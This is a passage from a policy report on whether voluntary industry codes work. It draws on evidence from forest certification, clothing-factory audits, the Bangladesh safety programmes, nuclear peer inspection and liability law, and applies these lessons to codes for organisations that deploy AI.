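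Deforestation is also a narrow test of a programme that permits logging, because a company can keep its forest standing and still let hunters use its roads. *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (Zwerts et al., 2024) analysed 1.3 million camera-trap photos from 14 logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo. The cameras recorded mammals more often in FSC-certified concessions, especially those weighing over 10 kg, such as forest elephants and gorillas. The study had no photos from before certification, so some of the difference may be due to selection.

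Auditors' records also provide evidence of how forests are managed. When auditors find a problem, they issue a request for corrective action, which the forest's managers must deal with to gain or keep the certificate. Blackman and colleagues cite a study of 129 certified forests in 21 countries, in which most requests called for substantive changes on the ground. In Mexico, however, *Does Forest Certification in Developing Countries Have Environmental Benefits?* (Blackman, Raimondi and Cubbage, 2014) examined 1,162 requests in 35 forests and found that most concerned minor procedural matters. The records don't show what managers would have done if auditors had not made these requests.

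The evidence about workers is weaker still. In Mexico, auditors' requests dealt more with social, economic and legal issues than with environmental changes on the ground, so auditors were evidently paying attention to people. But a request to correct a safety procedure doesn't show that fewer workers were injured, and the controlled studies in the review mainly measured effects on trees.

### Does any of this apply to the association's code?

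Nearly all of these studies are about FSC. The Swedish study comes closest to testing an industry's label, because it also covered PEFC, an international certification system that landowners' groups started and that endorsed SFI in 2005. Neither label reduced breaches of the habitat rules. This is weak evidence that the industry-backed label was no worse than FSC, at least on this measure.

The American studies of SFI are more favourable but don't account for selection. In one, loggers were more likely to follow recommended practices when they delivered to an SFI-certified mill. In another, landowners with either label had stronger practices for protecting wildlife and plants than uncertified landowners. A survey of certified forest managers in the United States and Canada found substantial changes, but it relied on the managers' own accounts.

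The association's figures show that the share of members' raw material that came from trained loggers rose from 34% in 1995 to 80% in 1997. Over roughly the same period, the share of harvested land that participants replanted or reseeded within two years stayed at 96–97%. The programme clearly changed what companies did by getting loggers into training. But the replanting rate was already too high to improve much, so we can't use it to tell whether the training helped.

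### Rival codes for AI deployers

The forestry case suggests that competition can strengthen a code's rules and checks when an important buyer compares the alternatives. Unlike its customers, Home Depot could pay for an expert comparison. The Congressional Research Service found that suppliers and retailers, rather than consumers, drove most of the demand for certified wood.

Suppose recruitment agencies can choose between two AI codes. One requires an outside auditor to test an agency's screening tools for bias, and the other requires only a written policy. All the figures below are invented.

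| For each agency | Strict code | Easy code |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying | £30,000 | £5,000 |
| Extra business if clients can compare the codes | £50,000 | £10,000 |
| Net gain | £20,000 | £5,000 |
| Extra business if clients can't tell them apart | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Net gain | −£10,000 | £15,000 |

Agencies do better under the strict code if clients can compare the codes, which gives the association behind the easy one a reason to tighten its rules. If clients can't compare them, every agency does better under the easy code, and having a second code makes things worse because agencies can leave the strict one for the easy one.

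A large employer that hires through agencies could play the role Home Depot did. It has the staff to read both codes, and a reason to read them if it could be liable for discrimination. Job applicants have much less influence because they rarely choose which agency an employer uses. This kind of competition may be most likely in health care, where several organisations have already issued AI frameworks and hospitals are large enough to be worth competing for. Buyers would also need information to compare the codes. Both forestry programmes eventually began publishing audit summaries, but among the AI codes only the Dutch insurers' offers anything similar.

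The stricter code would not necessarily do more good overall. Sample reports that many people in forestry thought FSC's standards were becoming so restrictive that few companies could meet them and stay profitable. In 2011 SFI covered 58 million acres in the United States and FSC covered 33 million. If the two areas did not overlap, SFI could have matched FSC's total effect by improving each acre 57% as much. Similarly, a modest AI code that most recruiters follow could protect more applicants than a demanding one that few can afford, provided the modest code changes what recruiters do.

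Buyers will also press hardest on the problems that could hurt them. Home Depot acted because campaigners had made forest destruction a problem for the company. An employer might insist that an agency's tool doesn't discriminate unlawfully, but it has less reason to care whether rejected applicants get an explanation. Unless applicants, regulators or campaigners give employers a reason to care, two competing codes could both leave out a requirement to explain rejections.

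## Did clothing industry codes improve conditions in factories?

In forestry, a large customer pushed an industry to tighten its code. Clothing brands went further and wrote their own codes for suppliers. They have sent auditors into factories for about 30 years, but most researchers have found only modest improvements. Auditors often miss violations, and buyers have kept ordering from factories that did badly. Results were better in Bangladesh after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in 2013, when many buyers threatened to stop ordering from factories that did not make repairs. An organisation that buys an AI system is in a similar position to a brand that buys clothes, so this evidence is relevant to whether a code changes what its members buy.

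### How brands regulate factories they do not own

A clothing brand usually buys from factories it doesn't own. It adopts a code on matters such as wages, working hours, safety and child labour, and sends auditors to check whether its suppliers comply. If the auditors find violations, the factory gets a list of corrections to make. In theory, the brand then orders more from factories that comply and less, or nothing, from those that don't.

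Each of these codes usually belongs to one brand, so a factory with several customers may have to follow several codes. The scheme closest to an association code is Worldwide Responsible Accredited Production (WRAP), which the American clothing manufacturers' association founded. It certifies factories, not brands, and the factories pay for their own audits. Companies, universities and campaign groups jointly run the Fair Labor Association, so it is not a trade association. Its rules cover how brands buy as well as how factories treat workers.

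After the Rana Plaza disaster, a group of mostly European brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding agreement with trade unions. A group of mostly North American companies set up its own programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety.

The main studies cover single-brand codes and the two Bangladeshi programmes. They don't test WRAP separately, so the scheme most like an association code has the least evidence.

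### Fewer violations on paper

Early research found little improvement. *Does Compliance Pay?*, by Distelhorst and Locke, lists several studies that found major violations persisted in factories under private codes, including Locke, Qin and Brause's 2007 study of Nike's factory audits. In a review of the field, Esbenshade (2012) concluded that change in clothing factories had been "minimal", although tens of thousands of them had been under codes and monitoring for a decade or more. She did find some progress on paying required wages, reducing child labour, and health and safety.

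More recent figures appear better. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Compared with its first audit, a supplier's second typically recorded 0.9 fewer violations, and its fourth recorded 2.8 fewer.

But an audit counts only the violations that the auditor notices and reports. If a factory has *V* violations and the auditor records a share *d* of them, the number on paper is

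*R* = *V* × *d*.

A drop in recorded violations can mean that a factory corrected some of them or that it learned to hide more. Suppose a factory has ten violations and the auditor records eight. If a later report lists only four, the factory may have corrected five violations while the auditor still recorded 80% of the rest, or it may have corrected none and hidden more of them, so that the auditor recorded only 40%.

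Factories hide violations. *Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?* (Riles, 2021) reviews a book by Sarosh Kuruvilla, who had access to a large auditing company's records and found that more than half the audits in certain countries were unreliable. In China, consultants coached factories to pass audits even when their working conditions did not meet the codes.

His book, *Private regulation of labor standards in global supply chains* (2021), therefore includes an analysis of only reliable audits, more than 20,000 over seven years. Kuruvilla and his co-researchers argue that private codes have not produced lasting improvements for workers. There are exceptions, such as the factories supplying one home products retailer, which improved remarkably quickly. Wages also rose over time and stayed above the legal minimum, but below what workers need to live on. Without a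 comparison group, it is impossible to tell how much of that rise the codes caused.

In *Field Opacity and Practice-Outcome Decoupling*, Kuruvilla, Liu and colleagues tested whether Chinese factories behave better for customers that matter more to them, using data from a clothing supplier and a home products retailer. Factories that sold a larger share of their output to the buyer, or had supplied it for longer, did not have fewer violations on wages, hours, overtime pay and social security. Neither did factories with higher audit scores. A factory's ownership and location mattered more.

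### What auditors miss

In 2012 a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions that the locked exits violated.

Short and colleagues cite this case as a reason to doubt audit reports. Their study examines what affects the number of violations that auditors record. They compared audits of the same supplier, so lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry, can't explain the results. The auditing company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it is less likely that certain auditors were sent to worse factories.

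| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| An auditor on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The factory or its agent paid, not the buyer | 8% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| One more training course for the best-trained auditor | About 2% more |
| Unannounced visit, compared with announced | About 3% more, but possibly chance |

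The researchers suggest that returning auditors look mainly for the problems they found last time, or become too friendly with managers. More experienced auditors also recorded more violations, although each extra year of experience added fewer than the one before.

Each of these effects is small, but they can add up. In the researchers' model the effects multiply, so an all-male team that includes a returning auditor and is working at the factory's expense would record

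0.92 × 0.96 ÷ 1.07 ≈ 0.83

times as many violations as a new, mixed team working for the buyer. That is about 17% fewer, which would reduce an average report from 6.5 violations to 5.4. It could matter a great deal if the missing violation is a locked fire exit, since the count gives a locked exit the same weight as any other breach.

The result for payment is less secure than the result for returning auditors because the payer, unlike the auditor, was not assigned by availability. A factory that pays for its own audit may also prepare for it more carefully. However, research in other fields suggests that auditors are more lenient with clients who pay them, and Short and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Gujarat, India, as part of this evidence. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, the state's pollution regulator, the factories and their auditors all agreed that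 the existing audits were unreliable. To test a remedy, researchers gave 233 of 473 industrial plants a new system that assigned auditors at random. The concern about leniency also applies to WRAP, because the factory pays for its audit.

The small difference between announced and unannounced visits is surprising, because announced visits gave factories several weeks' notice, which should have been enough time to unlock an exit or coach the staff. But factories that falsify their working-hours records all year may not need time to prepare.

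*Governing Global Supply Chain Sustainability through the Ethical Audit Regime* (LeBaron, Lister and Dauvergne, 2017) argues that audits serve companies better than they serve workers, and that laws such as Britain's Modern Slavery Act have made auditing look more legitimate. By this account, adopting an audit code is largely symbolic. *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics* (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2016) partly answers this criticism. It found that suppliers were more likely to improve when their auditors were well trained, when buyers worked with them cooperatively and when they also faced pressure at home. The criticism would be wrong about audits in general only if these conditions were common, and the Chinese evidence suggests that they are not.

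### A buyer that ignored its own audits

Even an accurate audit achieves little if the buyer does not act on it. *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation* (Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin, 2019) matched factory audits with purchase orders at a North American sportswear company, which it calls Active. The company had a strong reputation for its labour standards and bought from about 70 factories at a time. The study covered 1,940 violations and all 6,403 orders that the company placed between January 2012 and June 2015.

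Active's compliance staff visited factories, explained the law to managers and followed up by email and telephone. By the end of the study, the company considered two-thirds of the violations corrected.

In November 2012, auditors found 17 uncorrected violations at a clothing factory called Factory 101 in the study. They included excessive overtime and unpaid overtime premiums, and production records showed people working on weekends when the wage records showed nobody at work. Yet the factory's orders rose from $468,000 that season to $543,000 and then $616,000. Active placed the last of these after another audit had found that workers who did not want to work overtime on Saturdays had to apply in writing for leave.

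When the compliance staff asked the manager of Factory 101 to keep records of how he disciplined workers, he replied, "I will not do this." Active eventually dropped the factory over its labour standards. Much of the work went to a more compliant factory, even though it charged more.

Factory 2, another clothing supplier, had corrected all its known violations by mid-2014. That year it received its lowest seasonal order, worth $1.5 million. In October, auditors found 12 new violations and falsified working-hours records. Active placed five more orders within about a month, and its orders reached $2.3 million within three months. Only 3% of the items were due by March 2015, so Active could probably have waited to see whether conditions improved. It later dropped Factory 2 for poor quality and late deliveries, just as the factory's labour record was improving again.

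The two factories fit a wider pattern. Across all suppliers, moving from the half with fewer violations to the half with more was associated with an extra $243,000 in orders the following season. That is large compared with the average factory's orders of about $390,000 a season, but the margin of error is wide, from $21,000 to $465,000. The difference was not significant in some versions of the analysis, but no version showed that factories won more orders by reducing their violations.

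Active may not have been deliberately rewarding bad employers, since a growing factory might break overtime rules and win more orders for the same reason. But a factory manager looking at orders would have seen little financial reason to improve, other than the risk of losing Active as a customer. Of the 13 factories that Active dropped during the study, ten came from the half with more violations, but according to the company's records, only about one in five of the factories it dropped lost its business because of their labour standards.

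### Why purchasing and compliance pull apart

The usual explanation is that a buyer's departments have different goals. Compliance staff ask a factory to cut overtime, while purchasing staff ask the same factory for lower prices and faster delivery. Riles reports Kuruvilla's finding that compliance departments tend to have too little money, work separately from purchasing staff and have little influence over orders.

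The price brands paid to Bangladeshi factories fell by 13% after Rana Plaza, according to *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018), so factories had to improve their buildings while earning less for each garment. Anner also reports that buyers had shortened delivery times, and he argues that these pressures contribute to low wages and unsafe conditions.

Price does not seem to explain the link between violations and orders at Active, however, because the link remained when Amengual and colleagues accounted for prices and late deliveries. They blame inflexible relationships between Active and its factories. Active chose its factories six to nine months before placing orders, and it could not easily move work elsewhere each time an audit went badly. This stability made the code harder to enforce, although stable relationships are often thought to protect workers because buyers who can leave at any moment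 have little reason to help a factory improve.

Other buyers have done better. Distelhorst and Locke studied exporters in 36 countries and found that those which improved their compliance won more orders on average, mainly in clothing. *Cooperation and Punishment* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) examined the clothing company Gap's code and found that a failing audit grade made factories improve if it came with a threat of fewer orders. The grade and the threat seem to work together, which would explain why good audits alone achieved so little elsewhere.

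The Fair Labor Association asks for something close to this when it says members should "demonstrate a correlation between purchase orders and supplier [labor] evaluation results". This is a good rule because someone can check it using records the buyer already keeps. Active would not have met it, judging by its orders from 2012 to 2015.

### What was different in Bangladesh

Rana Plaza's collapse killed 1,134 workers. Journalists and campaigners focused on the brands that had bought from factories in the building, and many brands agreed to far stronger commitments than before.

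The Accord bound the brands as well as the factories. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) explains that an outside arbitrator could settle disputes over the Accord's safety standards and the brands' commitments to fund safety programmes. The board included trade union representatives, and its chair came from the International Labour Organization, a UN agency. A brand that neglects its own code normally answers only to its customers, but under the Accord unions could hold a brand to its promises.

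The Alliance's members ran their own programme. They agreed on safety standards to write into their contracts with factories, and set up a body to inspect for compliance.

The two were similar in other ways. Both published inspection results for individual factories, so outsiders could see which ones still had repairs to make. Under both, a factory that refused to make the repairs would lose future orders. Ahsan and Iqbal consider this threat the main reason the safety drive succeeded (*Does social compliance lead to export upgrading?*, 2025).

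The threat was also much harder to avoid than one from a single brand. *The Impact of Accord & Alliance Compliance Measures on RMG Firm Performance* (Hossain, Iqbal and Chowdhury, 2025) reports that about 2,000 companies, or nearly 60% of the industry, took part in one programme or the other. While the manager of Factory 101 could defy Active and hope to find other customers, a Bangladeshi factory that defied the Accord risked losing most of its large European customers at once.

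### Safer factories, at whose expense?

The best evidence comes from a randomised experiment. Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* studies a Bangladeshi law that requires factories to have safety committees of workers and managers. According to J-PAL, only 210 of 1,549 factories under the government's supervision had formed a committee by mid-2017.

Boudreau worked with the Alliance's 29 members and 84 of their suppliers, which employed nearly 92,000 people. The Alliance enforced the law at a randomly chosen half of the factories first and left the other half until later. Enforcement consisted of a little training and six months of close monitoring, with compulsory reports, telephone calls and visits. Because the order was random, selection can't explain the difference between the two groups.

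Compliance with the law rose by 0.22 standard deviations, a measure of how widely factories differ. An index of physical safety and awareness rose by 0.16 standard deviations, which would move an average factory from the 50th percentile to roughly the 56th. In the 62 factories with suitable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by 15–16%. Boudreau found no loss of wages, jobs or productivity.

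Recorded injuries rose slightly, mainly minor ones. Boudreau had expected that stronger committees might make workers more willing to report injuries, so the rise probably reflects better reporting. A brand that judged factories only by their injury registers might have penalised the ones that were becoming safer.

The improvement was fairly small and may not have lasted. Several months later, the factories still complied better with the law, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant. All the gains came from factories that were already well managed. In badly managed factories, safety did not improve and workers became less satisfied with their jobs. The threat of losing orders may not improve conditions if managers don't know how to organise the work.

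The comparison factories were also Alliance suppliers, so the experiment measured only what enforcing one more rule added to the rest of the programme. It didn't measure the effect of repairing hundreds of buildings, which may well have done more to prevent another disaster. The Alliance helped fund the study but could neither review it before publication nor block it.

Hossain and colleagues studied how the two programmes affected businesses, using difference-in-differences to compare 179 participating companies with 143 others. Participants' labour productivity rose, but the study found no effect on profits or access to markets. The productivity result fits Boudreau's finding that safety work did not slow production. The lack of a measured effect on profits may explain why factories had not made the improvements voluntarily.

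Ahsan and Iqbal add that the factories had to pay for compliance, even though brands had committed under the Accord to fund safety. In their preliminary results, factories that complied did less to improve product quality and adopted more cost-saving and monitoring technology. They warn that buyers could also use their power to force prices down.

*Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* is much more critical. It estimates that Bangladesh had 33.3% fewer garment factories by 2016, and 28.3% fewer people working in them by 2017, than it would have had without the disaster and the response to it. The estimate uses a synthetic control, a weighted mix of comparable cases that tracked Bangladesh's industry before 2013.

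VoxEU, an economics website, puts the industry's workforce at over 4 million. If that was 28.3% lower than it would otherwise have been, about 1.6 million jobs were missing. But the 28.3% estimate covers everything that changed after the collapse, including a higher minimum wage and buyers who left because of the bad publicity. Boudreau found no job losses, but she studied only factories that had stayed in business, so her finding does not contradict the estimate. The buyers' programmes probably eliminated some jobs in small, unsafe factories, but these studies don't show how many.

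These studies also can't show whether arbitration made a difference, because Hossain and colleagues combined the two programmes and Boudreau's favourable result comes from the Alliance, which did not have the Accord's union seats. Buyers evidently can improve safety without a union on the board, at least while they are attentive. Whether they stay attentive may depend more on who else has a say. When the Alliance's five-year programme ended in 2018, 22 of its 29 members joined a successor called Nirapon, according to an earlier version of Boudreau's paper, *Multinational enforcement of labor law*. Nirapon left Bangladesh in 2021. The RMG Sustainability Council, which brings together exporters, mostly European brands and trade unions, was still working there in 2025. This is only one comparison, and the two organisations had different customers as well as different boards.

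### Does a deployer's code affect what it buys?

A deployer buys an AI system, so it corresponds to the brand in this comparison. Suppose a recruitment agency has signed a code that requires it to test screening tools for bias. Its compliance officer tests a tool and finds that it shortlists too few disabled applicants. The purchasing manager renews the contract anyway because the tool is cheap and already connected to the agency's other software. The agency could truthfully say in its annual report that it did the test, but applicants still face the same tool.

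An association could look for this by comparing test results with contracts, as Amengual and colleagues compared audits with orders. In a hypothetical example, its members have 80 contracts due for renewal.

| Result of the member's own test | Contracts due | Renewed unchanged if tests hardly matter | Renewed unchanged if tests matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool passed | 40 | 36 (90%) | 36 (90%) |
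| Tool failed | 40 | 34 (85%) | 8 (20%) |

A written policy would look the same in both cases. The association would still need to know that the tests were honest, because members could make their records look consistent by passing every tool they wanted to keep. As in the clothing industry, it would help if someone other than the seller paid for the tests.

The timing of tests would also matter. Active chose its factories months in advance, and a deployer may commit to a system for several years. A test done after the deployer signs the contract can't affect the purchase, unless the contract lets the deployer suspend the system or leave. A code could therefore require members to test before they sign and to keep a right to withdraw.

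The comparison between clothing brands and AI deployers is weakest on bargaining power. Brands are often stronger than the factories they buy from, while many deployers are much weaker than their vendors. A small recruiter that threatens to leave a large software company may get no reply, and a hospital may have no practical alternative to the system that holds its patient records. Brands could make factories pay for improvements, but a deployer that wants extra testing may have to pay for it itself.

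Joint action could help, as it did in Bangladesh. If most recruiters refused to buy a tool without certain test results, its vendor would have more reason to provide them. But competition law may limit how far rival companies can agree on whom to buy from. The Alliance also included the world's two largest retailers, and few associations of deployers have members that matter as much to AI vendors as those retailers did to factories.

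Deployers have an advantage over clothing brands because they control part of the process themselves. A brand needs the manager's help to unlock a fire exit in someone else's factory, whereas a recruiter using a screening tool can change the cut-off score, have a person read the rejected applications or stop using the tool for certain jobs without asking the vendor. For a small deployer, the parts of a code that cover these decisions may be the most likely to change anything.

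## When do sanctions and outside checks make a code effective?

Bangladeshi factories made repairs because they could have lost most of their customers by refusing. Few trade associations can threaten a penalty that serious. They can expel a member, but competition law restricts harsher penalties, and many companies can do without membership. The voluntary schemes with the best records had outside support, usually from a regulator that inspected companies anyway. AI codes could get similar support from courts, insurers and large customers. So far this support is patchy, and in the United States the legal benefit of following a recognised AI framework shrank in 2026.

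### Penalties or peer pressure?

King and Lenox set out two theories when they tested Responsible Care. The first, from economics, is that members will cheat on a code to save money unless the association can catch and punish them, and that companies that intend to cheat will be especially keen to join. The second is that informal pressure can be enough, because executives don't want their peers to shame them, managers across an industry come to share ideas about how a respectable company behaves, and companies copy practices that seem to work elsewhere.

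The pollution results favoured the first theory, since members faced peer pressure but no real penalties and improved no faster than other companies. But Responsible Care was a poor test of peer pressure, which depends on reliable information about conduct, as fines do. Members assessed themselves, so chief executives had little way of knowing which other members were performing badly.

### Small fines that work

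The best-known evidence for mild penalties comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) compared communities that had managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, some for centuries, with others that had failed. The lasting communities used what Ostrom called graduated sanctions, penalties that started small and rose with the seriousness of the offence and the number of earlier offences. In some Japanese villages, for example, a guard who caught someone breaking the rules on common land could settle a minor offence for a little cash or saké.

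Such fines were often too small to make cheating unprofitable. Ostrom's explanation is that most people will follow a rule if they believe most others do. A small fine reminds the offender that someone is watching and reassures everyone else that the guards are catching cheats. Heavy penalties are needed only for people who keep breaking the rule.

Graduated sanctions were one of eight features that Ostrom found in the lasting communities. In those communities, it was also clear who could use the resource and where its boundaries were. The rules suited local conditions, and most of the people they affected could help change them. The monitors were users themselves or answered to the users. People could settle disputes cheaply, and the government did not challenge their right to organise. Larger systems were built from smaller ones.

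An association of AI deployers has some of these features, because its members are known and help to write the rules. Monitoring is harder, since a farmer can see a neighbour taking water out of turn, but a recruiter can't see whom another agency's software rejects. The more serious difference is that farmers who took too much water harmed one another, so the people making the rules wanted them to work. Job applicants whom a screening tool wrongly rejects don't belong to the recruiters' association, so its members lack that reason to make the rules work.

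Among the AI codes, the Dutch insurers' framework comes closest to having graduated sanctions. Insurers made corrections under the association's protocol on late premiums, which suggests that a mild first response can be enough when someone has checked compliance.

### How large must a penalty be?

Write *c* for what a member saves by not complying, *p* for the chance that the association catches and punishes it, and *F* for the penalty. Complying costs *c* for certain, while cheating costs *pF* on average. A member that cares only about money will comply if

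*pF* > *c*, or equivalently *F* > *c* / *p*.

In the 50-firm model, the safeguard cost a firm £0.3 million more than it saved. If a firm that skips it has a one-in-four chance of being punished, the penalty must exceed £1.2 million (£0.3 million ÷ 0.25) to make skipping it unprofitable.

One in four may be optimistic, because *p* combines several chances. If the association inspects half its members, its inspectors notice three-quarters of the cheating and it punishes two-thirds of the cheats they find, then

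*p* = 1/2 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/4.

If any of these chances is zero, no fine is large enough to deter violations. This could help explain why outside certification had no measurable effect on chemical plants' emissions, which the auditors did not check. At the sportswear company Active, auditors did find violations, but the purchasing staff kept placing orders.

The last column of the table shows what membership would have to be worth, ignoring interest, if the only penalty were expulsion for five years.

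| Chance that a cheat is punished | Penalty must exceed | Membership must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 | £0.3m | £60,000 a year |
| 1 in 2 | £0.6m | £120,000 a year |
| 1 in 4 | £1.2m | £240,000 a year |
| 1 in 10 | £3m | £600,000 a year |
| 1 in 20 | £6m | £1.2m a year |

These sums are large compared with what most associations offer. Training and group discounts count towards the total, because an expelled company loses them. Lobbying mostly doesn't, because a company benefits from a favourable law even if it isn't a member. A label that customers value would add much more. If it brings in £0.4 million of business a year, losing it for five years costs £2 million, which is enough to deter cheating when the chance of being caught is one in four.

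By the same arithmetic, a small first fine deters little. If a cheat has a one-in-four chance of being caught, a £20,000 fine costs it £5,000 on average, while cheating saves it £300,000. Graduated sanctions can work here only if most members already have some other reason to comply.

### What competition law allows

An association could in theory make up the difference with heavy fines or by organising a boycott of the offender. In the 1930s, an association of American dress designers, the Fashion Originators' Guild, tried something similar to stop shops from selling copied designs. It sent investigators into shops, barred members from trading with listed offenders, ran its own tribunals and fined members who broke the rules. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled that the scheme violated competition law, and would have done so even if copying designs had been illegal.

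Expelling a member carries less legal risk. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled that Northwest Wholesale Stationers, a buying cooperative for office-supply shops, had not automatically broken the law by expelling one of its members. The Court said that such an expulsion should be presumed to harm competition only if the cooperative has market power or controls something that companies need to compete.

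Expulsion is most likely to be lawful when the expelled company can manage well without membership, but it also deters least in that case. An association whose members can't do without it has a stronger threat but must take more care in using it. Clear criteria, a fair hearing and an outside body to judge the case all make a legal challenge less likely to succeed.

### Nuclear operators inspect each other

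The most cited example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American electricity companies founded it in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The political scientist Joseph Rees described how it worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' shared reputation, because they feared that another serious accident anywhere could end the industry.

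Every company that ran a nuclear plant, a few dozen in all, joined INPO. INPO regularly sent teams to inspect each plant and then graded it. The teams included engineers from competing companies, who knew what a well-run plant looked like and took ideas back to their own plants. INPO kept its reports from the public, but the chief executives met every year and learned how their plants compared. Responsible Care relied on similar meetings, but its executives saw each other's self-assessments rather than inspection results.

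Peer pressure still had limits. INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the company's directors condemning its management, and the top executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO depended on the regulator's power. In terms of the compliance condition, INPO made detection likely, while the penalty came from the regulator.

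The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill noted that the nuclear companies' mutual insurer also considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. In 2011 the commission recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling. It wanted the institute to be separate from the oil industry's trade association, as INPO doesn't lobby and the commission thought that lobbying for the industry compromised the association as a setter of safety standards.

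Plants did become more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common measure of reliability, fell from about seven per reactor a year in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. But every company had joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members for comparison. The many new rules the regulator imposed after Three Mile Island and operators' growing experience may also have contributed to the improvement.

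Companies also lose money whenever a reactor is idle. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) studied American reactors that price-regulated utilities had sold to companies competing in the electricity market. Their safety improved after the sale compared with other reactors. All the reactors belonged to INPO throughout, so something other than membership must have made the difference. A stronger financial incentive to keep the plants running is a plausible explanation. INPO probably helped, but nobody knows how much of the improvement it caused.

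Few deployers are in a comparable position. A country has thousands of recruitment agencies, most of them small, and a scandal at one is unlikely to close the rest. Hospitals may be the closest match, since they are fewer, already face inspections and employ professionals who could assess each other's work.

### Promises that companies kept

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel have studied what makes companies keep such promises. They looked at the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, which is a government programme, not an association code. A plant that agrees to monitor its own compliance and report any violations it finds can receive a lower penalty for them.

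*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008), the first version of Toffel and Short's research, found that plants that committed to police themselves later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators inspected them less. But the evidence for both effects came from plants with clean records. Among plants with a history of violations, it found no sign of improvement, and regulators did not significantly relax their scrutiny.

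Joining the programme demands more of a plant than signing most codes would, because the plant has to tell the regulator that it broke the law. Joining still did not predict improvement at plants with poor records, so signing a code probably won't either.

Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) examined when companies keep such commitments, using industrial plants subject to the US Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators heavily monitored them and their competitors, and also if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

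The first two findings may differ because surveillance and threats, though both forms of pressure, act at different times. If a regulator tells a company to sign up or face a penalty, the company can remove the threat by signing. Inspections continue after it signs, which gives it a reason to do what it promised. An explicit threat also brings in companies that would not otherwise have joined, and these may be the least likely to follow through. Short and Toffel put more weight on motivation, arguing that threats can undermine a company's own sense that it ought to comply. Their results fit both explanations.

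The 2008 study found that regulators inspected self-policing plants with clean records less often, but the 2010 study suggests that inspections help keep plants honest. If the chance of detection in the 50-firm example fell from one in four to one in eight, the necessary penalty would double to £2.4 million. Companies with clean records may not need the pressure of inspections, at least for a while, but a regulator that stops visiting will be slow to notice if their behaviour changes.

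For AI codes, this suggests that an association can't easily replace an inactive regulator. The same code might work well in insurance, where supervisors already visit companies, but do very little among recruiters that no regulator has ever inspected.

### When breaking a promise is deception

A code is voluntary, but a company that falsely claims to follow one can face legal consequences, because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. In 2012 the FTC accused Google of bypassing the privacy settings of users of Apple's Safari browser. It also charged that Google had falsely claimed to follow the code of the Network Advertising Initiative, a trade association for online advertisers. Google paid $22.5 million to settle the case and did not admit wrongdoing.

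The FTC could demand that much because Google was already under an order from an earlier case. A company that deceives consumers for the first time usually gets an order to stop and no fine, so a deployer with no such history has less to fear.

Organisations that check compliance can also be liable. TRUSTe, whose privacy seal Edelman had criticised, agreed in 2014 to pay $200,000 after the FTC alleged that it had skipped the yearly reviews it promised in more than 1,000 cases.

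EU consumer law deals with codes more directly. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans companies from falsely claiming to have signed a code. Breaking a code that a company says it follows can also count as misleading, but only if the commitment is firm and verifiable and the breach could affect what consumers decide to buy. This rule might cover a Dutch insurer that refused to let a customer reach a person, but almost certainly not one that failed to maintain an "open culture".

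Deception law therefore gives a cautious company a reason to prefer vague promises, or to follow a code without saying so. It also mainly protects customers. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a recruiter's tool is not the recruiter's customer, so they will usually have to rely on discrimination law.

### Codes as evidence of reasonable care

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable organisation would have. Courts often look at industry standards to decide what was reasonable, so these standards can affect companies that never agreed to them.

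In 1965 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a jury judging a hospital's care could consider national accreditation standards, state regulations and the hospital's own bylaws, though none of these settled the question alone. Dorrence Darling, a college football player, had broken his leg in 1960, and the hospital failed to notice that his cast was cutting off the blood supply. Surgeons later had to amputate the leg. The court rejected the hospital's argument that the jury should judge it only by what similar hospitals in the area normally did.

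Following common practice is not a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a reasonable precaution. An AI code with weak requirements might fail to protect its members for the same reason.

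California has now written a similar rule into its law on AI audits, SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026. When someone claims that a company's use of AI caused harm, an audit against an official standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Legislators dropped two stronger protections from earlier drafts, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An early draft made certification a defence to liability for injury or property damage, and a later one only presumed that a certified system's developer had taken reasonable care.

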